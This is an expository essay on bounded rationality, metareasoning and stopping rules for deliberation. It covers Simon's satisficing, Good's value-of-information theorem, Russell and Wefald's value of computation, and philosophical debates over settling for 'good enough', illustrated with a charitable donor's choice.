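# When to stop thinking about values: bounded rationality, metareasoning and stopping rules in people and AI systems

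## Why does a thinker with limited time need a rule for stopping?

Deliberation is the thinking a person does to improve a choice or judgment before making it. It takes time and effort, so anyone who deliberates must eventually stop and go with the best answer so far. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1940s about when to stop. Most of their work deals with choices that have a fixed aim, such as winning a game or sorting a letter correctly, but the question is harder when the thinker is unsure what to aim at.

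Suppose a woman has £5,000 to give away and is choosing between a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria and one that campaigns to get hens out of cages. She could read and argue about the choice for another hour, another month or the rest of her life without running out of things to think about.

Some of what she doesn't know is factual, such as how many deaths a thousand nets prevent, or whether farms keep the promises they make to campaigners. Some of it follows from what she already believes, but she hasn't worked it out. For example, she may believe that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, but never have multiplied the number of hens by the months each one spends in a cage. She is also unsure what to value, including whether a hen's misery weighs against a child's life at all and, if so, how heavily. Evidence can settle the facts, at least in principle, and she can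 check her own arithmetic. But there is no agreed way to check an answer about the hen and the child, so she can't tell when she has finished with that question. In practice these kinds of uncertainty overlap, since she may visit a farm to learn facts and come home caring about different things.

A reasoner without limits would not need a rule about when to stop thinking. The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent who maximizes expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. Most versions of the theory also assume logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it has no calculations left to do. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) quotes other philosophers who conclude that deliberation would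 be a "waste of time" for such an agent, or even "unintelligible".

An ideal reasoner might still need a rule for when to stop collecting evidence, since it can't work out by logic alone how many deaths a net prevents. It is also unclear whether logical omniscience would be enough to settle how to weigh the hen against the child. Unlimited computing power would give the reasoner that answer immediately, but only if the answer follows from things the donor already accepts.

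A bet on a digit of π is the classic illustration of how real people differ from this ideal. The definition of π fixes the millionth digit, which is 5, so on the standard theory anyone who knows the definition should stake any sum on 5. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out the problem in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. To comply with the theory, a person would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

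Everyone has a stopping rule, which determines at each point in deliberation whether to continue or take the current best answer. Even a donor who has never thought about when to stop has one. She reads until she is tired or the tax year ends, and that habit is her rule, whether or not she would defend it.

### Simon, Good and the price of thinking

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) came to the subject in the late 1930s, while working for an association of city managers and planning the doctoral thesis in political science that became *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Economists at the time modelled choice with "economic man", who knows all his options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve any optimization problem that results. Simon thought real administrators fell short of this in at least three ways. They know only some of the consequences of their choices. They think of very few of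 the possible options. And because the consequences lie in the future, they have to imagine how much they will value them, and they do this imperfectly. Simon's account therefore included the difficulty of judging value from the start, although his followers have mostly worked on the other two.

In his 1955 paper "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", Simon set out to replace economic man with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. According to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper, the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, in Simon's collection *Models of Man*. It means rational choice by an agent with limited time, information and computing power. Instead of maximizing, Simon proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it.

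Two of Simon's arguments bear on stopping. First, by his estimate, a chess player who relied on exact calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. If exact calculation is out of reach in a board game with fixed rules, there is little reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. Second, Simon argued that a thinker's own limits are part of her problem, though we usually think of the problem as something outside her. He suggested that part of the "environment" lies within the organism's own skin, because its memory and speed are givens of the problem just as prices are. On this view, the description of the donor's choice should include her two free evenings a week and her limited patience for statistics, along with the cost of a net.

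The British statistician I. J. Good worked on the same difficulty. He kept expected utility as what he called the ordinary principle of rationality, but pointed out in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. This became a distinction between two standards, described on a page at CogSci Summaries. Type I rationality means maximizing expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, while Type II takes that time and effort into account.

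Icard has a compact way of writing the second standard. Treat a way of deciding as a program *p*, and let

$$V(p) = U(p) - C(p)$$

where *U* measures how well the program does at its task and *C* is what it costs to run. Suppose a weekend of research would lead the donor to a gift worth 100, in whatever units she uses to count good done, at a cost to her of 2 in the same units. A year of research would lead to a gift worth 104 and cost her 60. Judged by *U* alone, she should take the year. With the costs included, the weekend scores 98 and the year 44.

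The sum works only because I supplied the 100 and the 104.

Icard says explicitly that the framework traces the consequences of assumptions about what is good and does not judge those assumptions. Simon likewise called reason "wholly instrumental". A donor who is still asking what should count as a good result has no settled *U* to put into the formula. The formula still helps her a little, because she can estimate the value of the evenings she would give up, but she can't calculate the benefit of more thought to weigh against it.

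Even with a settled aim, Type II rationality is hard to achieve, because the agent would have to manage its own deliberation perfectly. AI researchers have since proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which an agent meets if its program for choosing actions is the best one its machine can run. An essay at Edge illustrates the standard's appeal with a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull him clear is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

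Icard distinguishes two readings of "bounded rationality", which differ on whether someone who stops early falls short of rationality or achieves it. On the first, the ideal of rationality stays the same and people are limited in how close they can come to it. Chess offers some support for this reading, since a player with a winning move has a decisive reason to play it even if the move is hard to find. On the second, bounded rationality is a standard of its own, and a person who stops at the right time fully meets it. The psychologist Amos Tversky supported this reading in 1969 by arguing that a method of choosing that sometimes yields inconsistent preferences may still be the better method once the effort the alternatives take is counted.

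The second reading is more useful for deciding when to stop. The ideal can still be used to grade a thinker's final answer, but it is poor advice about how long to search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about arithmetic, where Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums but nobody would use them to teach children to add.

Many economists accommodated Simon's idea by adding people's limits to their models as constraints and still treating people as maximizers. Milton Friedman's method went further and allowed a model to treat people *as if* they maximized, whatever went on in their heads. That may be adequate for predicting prices, but it is little help to someone who wants to know when to stop, because it leaves out the process of deciding. Simon's idea of "good enough" requires an account of how the search runs and what ends it.

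### What an hour of thought costs

When the donor gives herself until Sunday to decide, she is metareasoning, which means reasoning about her own reasoning, including which thoughts to pursue and when to stop. In 1992, the computer scientist Doyle described the underlying problem as how one should think, "given that thinking requires effort". Much of the formal work on this problem involves estimating the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of thought, minus the value of the time and effort that step takes.

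Part of that cost arises because circumstances change while the thinker deliberates, as they do for the pedestrian. The rest is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time or computing power. The donor could spend her evening on paid work, on her children, or on another decision she has neglected, where an hour of thought might do more good.

The best stopping rule depends on whether the time limit is fixed or uncertain. Icard retells an example from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995). A machine reads handwritten zip codes and drops parcels into buckets. Its designer has several neural networks that can read the codes, each with a known accuracy and running time, and the more accurate ones may be slower. The machine jams if a parcel arrives before it has dealt with the last one. If the time limit is fixed, the best plan is to run the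 most accurate network that can finish in time. If the limit is uncertain, and parcels come quickly or at irregular intervals, the best plan is to run several faster networks in order of increasing quality, so that the machine soon has an answer and can improve on it if time allows.

A zip code has a right answer, and the designer knows how often each network finds it. Nobody has figures like that for an evening of moral reflection, so the calculation doesn't apply to the donor's question about hens and children. The advice to reach a provisional answer early may still apply. She doesn't know when illness or a lost job will end her chance to give, and if she has no view by then, the money may go to neither charity.

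Some AI systems now face the same trade-off in a form that researchers can measure. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token takes computing time, so the length of the trace roughly measures how much the model has deliberated.

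### Stopping for good and stopping for now

The end of the tax year may force the donor to act, but it doesn't force her to settle the question permanently. She can send the £5,000 to the bed-net charity in March and go on reading about hens in April. To justify giving now, she needs only to think that it beats waiting. Ending deliberation for good needs much more justification, because she has to think that no later argument, evidence or experience is likely to make the question worth revisiting.

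Keeping a question open takes effort, though. She has to remember where she had got to, and some of her attention stays on it. She also needs a reminder to return to it, such as a date in the diary or a promise to look again when a new study appears. Without one, in practice she won't return to the question, even if she calls it open.

Some acts make a decision final even if she means to revisit it. If she puts the £5,000 into a trust whose terms she can never change, she can keep thinking about hens for decades, but she can't change how that money is used. If she gives yearly instead, she can decide where next year's money goes based on what she believes then. The harder an act is to undo, the closer a temporary stop comes to a permanent one, and the stronger the case for thinking longer before acting.

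A person can compute the digit of π, check it and never return to it. The donor can't settle her question about value in this way, which is a reason to treat most of her answers as provisional. But if she reopens every commitment each spring, she will find it hard to keep any of them, and a charity that depends on her gift will find it hard to hire staff.

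## How is the worth of one more step of thought calculated?

To decide whether another hour of research is worthwhile, the donor has to compare the gift she would make now with the gift she expects to make after the hour. Stuart Russell, one of the two computer scientists behind the parcel-sorting example, and his colleague Eric Wefald built a general theory on this comparison, called rational metareasoning. They published it in 1991 in the paper *Principles of metareasoning* and the book *Do the Right Thing*. The theory starts from the idea that a computation is an action. A computation means a single step of thought, such as following one line of play in chess or doing one sum. Like other actions, it uses time and other resources, but its benefit comes only from its effect on what the thinker does afterwards.

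*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of calculating what a step of thought is worth to 1968, when J. E. Matheson adapted existing work on the value of information to the value of analysis. In the same year, I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. Chess also shows how much less computation a thinker needs when it chooses the right thoughts. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) points out that the computer Deep Blue had to evaluate 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, while Kasparov evaluated about three a second.

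### The formula and the stopping rule

Call the action the thinker would take now *α*, and the action she would take after a computation *S* *α_S*. A summary of the book's central chapter, by Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, gives the value of computation in a form that comes to

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\big] - TC(|S|)$$

where *U* is the utility of an action and *TC* is the cost of the time that *S* takes. The thinker doesn't know in advance what the computation will turn up, so she averages over the possible results. The stopping rule follows directly. She carries out the computation with the highest value, works out the values again, and continues until no computation has a positive value. Then she takes the action that currently looks best.

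Suppose the bed nets are worth 10 in the donor's units. She already has the figures on hens and cages but hasn't done the sum, and she thinks the campaign is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. Its average value is 8, so without further thought she buys nets and gets 10. If she does the sum, half the time she finds that the campaign is worth 12 and switches to it. The other half she finds that it is worth 4 and buys nets anyway. On average she then gets (12 + 10) / 2 = 11, which is 1 more than she gets without the sum, so she should do it if she values the time and effort it takes at less than 1.

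If the two possible answers had been 4 and 9, the calculation would have been worth nothing, because she would buy nets either way. She would be just as uncertain about the campaign, but that uncertainty would not affect her choice.

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that thinking hardest about whatever one is least sure of can be a serious mistake. Suppose one question is a toss-up where a wrong answer means a loss of 0.02, and on another the thinker is already 90 per cent sure but a wrong answer means a loss of 1. Settling the toss-up yields one bit of information, and settling the other yields about half a bit. But settling the toss-up reduces the expected loss by only 0.01, while settling the other reduces it by 0.1, ten times as much. Tuisov shows that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. But when losses are bounded, a computation that yields very little information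 about what the loss depends on can't be worth much on its own.

The worth of a thought also depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give a case with three options. The first is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance, the second 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and the third has a known value. Learning the true worth of either uncertain option takes 0.2 off the final payoff. If the known option is very poor, the best plan is to investigate the first option and keep the second in reserve. If the known option is worth 1, the best plan is to start with the second, because if it turns out to be worth only 0.25, the known option is there to fall back on. So nobody can give each question a fixed importance score and work down the list.

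All of this applies only to thinking that matters through its effect on the final choice. Tuisov excludes cases in which a step of thought changes the world while it is happening or has value in itself. If the donor enjoys reading about farming, the formula leaves out that enjoyment.

### How thinking can inform without new evidence

The figures in the donor's notebook already imply the answer to her sum, so a logically omniscient reasoner would gain nothing by doing it. But the donor is uncertain about what her figures imply, as the person betting on a digit of π was. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* treats this kind of uncertainty as a matter of probability. For example, the intuitive chance that a digit nobody has computed is odd is 0.5.

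To the thinker, a calculation is then much like a thermometer reading. She has probabilities for the possible results, sees one result, and revises her opinion. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thinking alone. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard 2014) accordingly analyses metareasoning in terms of the value of information.

A computation can be useful before it finishes. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, considered a computer program searching for a proof of a theorem. Before the search ends, its progress so far is evidence about whether the theorem is true. They used Bayes's rule to update the theorem's probability on that progress, then calculated whether to keep the program running or act immediately. Similarly, a person who has spent an hour looking for a flaw in an argument without finding one has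 some evidence that the argument is sound, although she would struggle to say how much more confident she should be.

### Why free information never hurts, and when it does

In 1967 Good published a short proof that an agent who maximizes expected utility should never turn down free information before a choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

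The proof compares two quantities. Let *k* stand for a possible result of the inquiry and *a* for an available act. If the agent chooses now, she gets

$$\max_a \sum_k P(k)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid k]$$

and if she waits for the result, she gets

$$\sum_k P(k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid k].$$

In the top line she picks one act and keeps it whatever *k* turns out to be. In the bottom line she picks the best act for each *k*. She could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so the bottom line can't be smaller. It is larger if she would do better by switching after some possible result. In the donor's case the top line is 10 and the bottom line is 11.

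If the theorem's assumptions hold, another step of thought has no expected downside except the time and other resources it uses, so these are the only reason to stop. If longer thinking predictably makes someone's choices worse, at least one of the assumptions must have failed.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out several of these conditions. Getting the information must not spoil the agent's options. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. The agent must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act given those beliefs. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to panic and choose badly, may have good reason not to look.

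Good's proof also assumes that the agent judges her choice by the same utilities before and after the inquiry, since the same *U* appears in both lines. The donor who works out a sum about hens meets this condition. If the inquiry might change what she cares about, the proof no longer covers her.

The result also depends on which theory of rational choice one accepts. Good used Leonard Savage's theory, which separates acts from the states of the world they act on. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, where the value of an act depends on what the act is evidence for. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Suppose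 you follow Jeffrey's theory and she offers you a free look inside the closed box before you choose. You would presumably refuse, because after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and that is evidence that the closed one is empty.

Bradley and Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. A donor who can say only that a month of a hen's misery matters somewhere between a little and a lot has imprecise desires.

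Skyrms extends Good's theorem to pure thinking. He drops any requirement about what the agent will learn or how, but keeps a condition on her present opinion of the process. This condition implies that her current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to end up with. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that farms keep their promises, she may expect an evening's thought to leave her at 90 or 30 per cent, as long as the possibilities average 60. The condition fails if she expects to end the evening at 80 per cent however the arguments go. In that case she doesn't regard the evening as a way of learning, and the theorem gives her no reason to spend it thinking.

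### Where looking one step ahead fails

Russell and Wefald's formula accounts for a computation and all the further thinking it leads to. That is hard to evaluate, so in practice they valued each computation as if it were the last before acting, which they called the single-step assumption. Later writers call this the myopic or greedy rule. It gives the right answer in the example with one sum, but it can fail when there are two.

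Suppose the nets are still worth 10, and the campaign is worth 8 plus two unknown amounts. One depends on how many hens the campaign reaches and the other on how long each hen would otherwise stay in a cage. Each amount is equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5, and the donor needs one step to work out each.

If she works out one of them and the news is good, the campaign's expected value rises to 9.5, which is still below 10. If the news is bad, it falls to 6.5. She buys nets in both cases, so the step has a one-step value of zero even before subtracting the effort it takes. A donor who follows the myopic rule therefore stops at once.

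But if both amounts are good, which happens a quarter of the time, the campaign is worth 11 and she gains 1 by switching. On average that is a gain of 0.25. She doesn't always need both steps to get it, because if the first amount is bad the campaign can reach at most 8 and she can stop there. She takes the first step for certain and the second half the time, an average of 1.5 steps. If each costs *c*, the plan is worth

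$$0.25 - 1.5c$$

which is positive when *c* is less than about 0.167. Had she committed herself to both steps in advance, the plan would have paid only below 0.125, so part of its value comes from her freedom to stop halfway.

Callaway and colleagues built a test case with the same structure, in which an emergency manager decides which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard costs 20. The manager starts with a 10 per cent probability of serious damage to each city, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and she would evacuate. One reassuring computer simulation lowers the probability to 5 per cent and the expected cost to 1, the same as the cost of evacuating. A second lowers the probability to about 3.3 per cent and the expected cost to 0.67, so she would not evacuate. A manager who considered the value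 of only one simulation at a time would see no point in running the first, because its result alone could not make staying better than evacuating.

The myopic rule errs only by stopping too soon. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it calls for another computation, the best possible policy does too, so a thinker can trust it when it calls for continuing. She can trust it when it calls for stopping only if it would also call for stopping in every situation that further thinking might lead to. The donor's case fails that test because, after one piece of good news, the remaining step would be worth 0.5 before cost, and the rule would call for taking it. The myopic rule is optimal when each further step improves the choice by less than the step before it.

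### Deliberation as a sequential decision problem

The general solution treats a whole course of thinking as a game of many moves against chance. The state of the game is what the thinker believes at that moment. At each state she can stop, in which case she collects the expected value of the option that looks best, or she can pay for a computation, which moves her to a new state of belief that depends on the result. Mathematicians call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. If *b* is her present state of belief and *b′* the state she would reach after a computation *c*, the value of being at *b* is

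$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a \mathbb{E}_b[U(a)],\ \ \max_c \big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,c] - \mathrm{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}.$$

The left-hand term is what she gets by stopping. The right-hand term is what she gets from the best available thought, assuming she makes the best choice at every step after it. She should continue exactly when the right-hand term is larger.

We solve such a problem by working backwards from the last decision. For example, the donor's two calculations cost 0.1 each. If the first has come out well, stopping gives her 10. Doing the second would give her 11 or 10 with equal chance, an average of 10.5, so after subtracting its cost this state is worth 10.4. If the first has come out badly, she stops with 10. The average of 10.4 and 10 is 10.2, and subtracting the cost of the first calculation leaves 10.1, which is more than the 10 she gets by not thinking at all.

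Hay and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average number of steps the best policy takes. The limit is the value of perfect information divided by the amount each step subtracts from the payoff. The value of perfect information is how much better the thinker would expect to do if she could learn everything relevant without that loss. For the donor, the limit is 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 steps, and the best plan takes 1.5 on average. For choices between an option with a known success rate and one about which the thinker initially knows nothing, they also prove that the best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 trials, where *c* is the amount each trial subtracts from the payoff. If *c* is 0.01, the maximum is 22 trials.

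In other cases there is no upper limit, and a rational thinker can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give an example. One option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The thinker can run simulated trials of the uncertain option. Whenever she has seen as many successes as failures, her beliefs are the same as at the start, so if it was worth starting, it is worth continuing, however much she has already spent. Balanced results can therefore keep her going for any length of time, although longer runs are increasingly unlikely and she eventually stops with probability one.

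The general solution is hard to compute because the number of belief states grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Callaway and colleagues used a planning problem in which the thinker looks for the best route through a branching tree and can reveal the reward at each point, with a penalty for each reveal. Each point is unrevealed, good or bad. A tree with three levels of branching has 15 points and about 14 million possible belief states. A fourth level raises these to 31 points and over 600 trillion states. They computed the exact solution for trees of two and three levels but not for larger trees, which would have taken much longer than six hours.

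*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, proves that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem, meaning that the extra work grows at a moderate rate. This helps less than it seems to, because a planner that had time to solve the original problem, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches, would hardly need to ration its thinking. The paper's method of setting up the metareasoning problem may even involve running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose. Metareasoning also takes time, and deciding how long to do it could lead to an endless regress.

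### Learning to estimate the value of a thought

Nobody can compute the exact value of a thought except in small problems, so in practice it has to be estimated. Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of steps ahead but considers thoughts about only one option at a time. It would handle the donor's two calculations correctly, since both concern the campaign. It doesn't apply directly to planning, where one discovery can change the value of many routes.

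Callaway and colleagues instead started from two quantities that are fairly easy to calculate. Provided that choices improve on average with more computation, the benefit of continuing to think, before costs, is at least the one-step value and at most the value of perfect information. In the donor's example the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit 0.25. They therefore estimate the value of a computation as a weighted mixture:

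$$\widehat{V} = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI} + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}} - w_4\,\mathrm{cost}$$

Here VOI₁ is the one-step value before cost, VPI is the value of perfect information, and VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only those unknowns that the computation bears on. The first three weights add up to 1, and the fourth allows for the cost of further steps that may follow. For the donor's first step, putting all the weight on VPI and setting *w*₄ to 1.5 gives the exact value, 0.25 − 1.5*c*. In general nobody knows the right weights, so the program tries different settings on thousands of practice problems and keeps those that score best.

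The simplest test concerned only when to stop. The program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence, each of which lowered its score. The program's score was never more than 5.19 per cent below that of the exact solution. Where the exact solution called for more than one piece of evidence, the program beat the myopic rule by between 6.78 and 35.8 per cent. The researchers also fitted the mixture directly to the exact values. When each piece of evidence lowered the score by 0.001, the fit put more weight on perfect information than on the one-step value. When each lowered it by 0.1, only the one-step value mattered, which makes sense because a long investigation would not have been worthwhile.

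Two harder tests were choosing among two to five options and planning a route through a tree of two to six levels. The table gives average scores after subtracting a penalty for thinking.

| How the program decided what to think about and when to stop | Choosing among options | Planning, per move |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.660 | too slow for large trees |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
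| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think for as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On trees small enough to solve exactly, the learned mixture achieved 98.4 per cent of the exact solution's performance. A general-purpose deep learning system, trained on more than 200,000 rounds of the task with options, scored only 0.58 on that task. The very poor results for thinking as long as allowed depend on the penalty the researchers set for each step. In the task with options, when the penalty was 0.0003 or less per step, the learned mixture no longer had a clear advantage over thinking as long as allowed.

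In the tornado scenario, the manager had 24 hours and either 10 or 30 cities to consider, and each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation with the learned mixture took one to three milliseconds. This method led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, even when the researchers counted a generous estimate of that time against it.

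These results are good, but the problems were all artificial and favourable to the method. Each had a definite score, and the program's starting probabilities were correct because the researchers had built the problems from them. The method also needs an exact model of what each computation might reveal, which Callaway and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The donor could draw up something like this model for her sums about hens, but she has no score to practise on when deciding how much a hen's misery matters.

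### Algorithms that can stop at any time

A simpler approach is to ignore individual thoughts and consider only how the quality of the answer grows with time. It suits anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and tend to improve it the longer they run. The sequence of neural networks in the parcel sorter works this way, and so does a person who ranks her options early and keeps revising the list.

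The designer runs such an algorithm on many typical problems and plots average quality against running time. Suppose the answers score 60 after one hour, 80 after two, 90 after three and 95 after four, and each hour of delay takes 8 points off an answer's value. The third hour adds 10 points, more than the delay takes away, but the fourth adds only 5, so the best time to stop is after three hours. If the curve flattens and then rises again, comparing one hour with the next can stop the algorithm too early, just as the myopic rule stopped the donor.

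A curve of averages may fit a particular problem badly, so some methods measure progress during the run. Lin and colleagues used an anytime planner that keeps an upper and a lower limit on the cost of reaching its goal. The rate at which these limits draw together as the planner works helps predict how much another round of planning would gain. They estimate the value of only one more round at a time, but repeat the estimate at every step, so a planner that acts now can still go back to thinking later. They report that this works well in practice despite its short horizon.

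Calculating the worth of another step also requires a value for the time it takes. Hay and colleagues studied a program that plays Go on a small board by simulating thousands of possible games before each move. They let it stop early when another simulation seemed unlikely to change its move, and save the unused simulations for later in the game. Each simulation it ran therefore meant giving up the good that simulation might do on a later move. They couldn't calculate the size of that loss, so they found a workable figure by trial and error. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the standard version. Saving simulations made the most difference when the number available per move was moderate. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with a great many, the extra simulations did little to improve later moves.

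## When is a good-enough answer the right place to stop?

Rational metareasoning requires an estimate of how much more thinking would improve the answer. A satisficer can do without this estimate because she decides what she would accept and searches until she finds it.

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the 1955 paper that set out to replace economic man, used the example of a man selling his house. The man regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This is his aspiration level, the standard an option must meet for him to take it. Buyers come one at a time, and he has to answer each before he hears from the next. The procedure goes like this:

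1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine the options in turn, in whatever order they come.
3. Take the first one that meets the level, and stop.
4. Over a series of such searches, raise the level if good options are easy to find and lower it if they are hard to find.

Simon called the fourth step a "vague principle", but it matters because lowering the standard normally lets a search end, while raising it leaves fewer options that pass. A searcher who finds nothing acceptable can also look for new options before lowering her standard, and Simon thought more persistent searchers rely on this more. He introduced the word "satisficing" for the procedure in a 1956 companion paper.

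The procedure can save a great deal of thought. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where the next eight moves by each player could unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, not for the best move, and so had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied 628 used-car dealers and found that 97 per cent relied on some form of satisficing. Most priced a car in the middle of the range for similar cars, then cut the price by roughly 3 per cent if it hadn't sold after about 24 days.

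### When satisficing and optimizing coincide

The house seller needs some way to arrive at $15,000. If he knows enough about the offers he is likely to get, he can calculate the best level, and then satisficing and optimizing are the same thing. Ferguson, in *Applications. Markov Models*, gives the calculation. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and waiting for each one costs *c*. If the seller holds an offer of *v*, the next offer beats it with probability 1 − *v*, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − *v*)/2 on average. The expected improvement is the product of the two. The best threshold is the point where this improvement just equals the cost of waiting:

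$$\frac{(1-v)^2}{2} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 1-\sqrt{2c}.$$

This is the same comparison as in the value of computation, but applied to an offer instead of a thought. Each offer reaches the threshold with probability 1 − *v*, so the search takes 1/(1 − *v*) offers on average.

| Cost per offer | Best threshold | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Average cost of search | Average left over |
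|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

When waiting costs a quarter as much, the seller should search twice as long. The last column equals the threshold because a seller who turns down an offer is back where he started, so he should refuse only offers worth less than starting again. Ferguson shows that the rule is the same even if the seller can go back to an earlier offer, because a seller who follows it never wants to.

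Setting the level too high can be much worse than setting it too low. If each offer costs 0.02, a seller who accepts any offer of at least 0.7 nets about 0.78 on average, nearly as much as under the best rule. A seller who insists on at least 0.95 waits for 20 offers on average, at a total cost of 0.4, and nets only 0.575.

The calculation assumes that the seller knows the distribution of offers, that each offer is independent of the last, that waiting always costs the same, and that he has no deadline. If he didn't know the distribution, he would learn something about his house's value from a run of low offers, as well as lose time, and he might regret turning down the first buyer.

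In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who must sell by a certain day. He pointed out that the seller can easily use a price by checking whether today's offer beats it, but needs almost complete information about the probability of every possible later offer to choose the best one. Simon's more "bumbling" seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts the price without calculating probabilities.

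In 1961 the economist George Stigler turned search back into a maximization problem. In his example, the buyer of a second-hand car searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected that the buyer would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complicated for him. He allowed that adjusting the aspiration level might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included.

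Simon also noted that a decision maker can find either the best answer to a simplified problem or a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. The threshold of 0.8 from the formula above is the best answer to a very simple problem.

### May a person knowingly take less than the best?

Suppose two buyers call on the same morning, one offering $16,000 and the other $25,000, and both offers are above the minimum Simon's seller has set. He takes the higher one, because he has both in front of him and gains nothing by ignoring the difference. When he does settle for a good-enough offer, it's because he can't know what later buyers would offer.

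In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote defended the more radical position that a person can rationally turn down something she knows to be better, even when taking it would have no downside, because what she has is good enough. In one of his examples, someone at work in the afternoon has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. He would enjoy a free snack that is within reach, but he leaves it alone because he is fine as he is.

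Slote's critics mostly accept satisficing when a person doesn't know all her options. The philosopher Tucker reports a consensus that she may then take the best option she knows of if it is good enough, and cites Philip Pettit and David Schmidtz among others. The disagreement is about cases like the snack, where she knows a better option is available. Pettit and Slote (1984) argued opposite sides of this question in *Satisficing consequentialism*. Pettit granted that a person who judges by consequences can have good, though not conclusive, reasons to adopt satisficing as a policy, but he argued that without some such reason the policy is irrational for anyone.

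Schmidtz's defence of satisficing depends on considering a person's goals together. Because she has many goals and limited time, she may do best overall by settling for enough on most of them. For example, she might accept a decent price for her house so that she can spend the spring with her children instead of looking for a better offer. She is satisficing on the price, but may be doing so as part of trying to make her life as a whole go as well as she can.

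The main question is whether "I have enough" can be a reason by itself. If the man leaves the snack because he values moderation or doesn't want to interrupt his work, then leaving it is the best option for him, and he hasn't settled for less. Slote needs a case with no such reason, and his critics then ask what reason the man has for leaving the snack. But most of us have turned down a snack simply because we had had enough, and it would be odd to call that irrational.

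Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, suggests that the answer depends on what one thinks is valuable. Elsewhere he says that "good enough" can mean either reaching a certain level of well-being or getting reasonably close to the best result available. He finds the first attractive if the good is something subjective, such as happiness or contentment. To show that a principle can be plausible given one set of values and not another, he uses Nietzsche's idea that society should maximize the excellence of its few most excellent members. He argues that someone who cares above all about excellence can at least make sense of that idea, but that nobody would want society to maximize the happiness of its happiest members. So a person who hasn't decided what is valuable may not yet be able to say whether settling for enough is reasonable.

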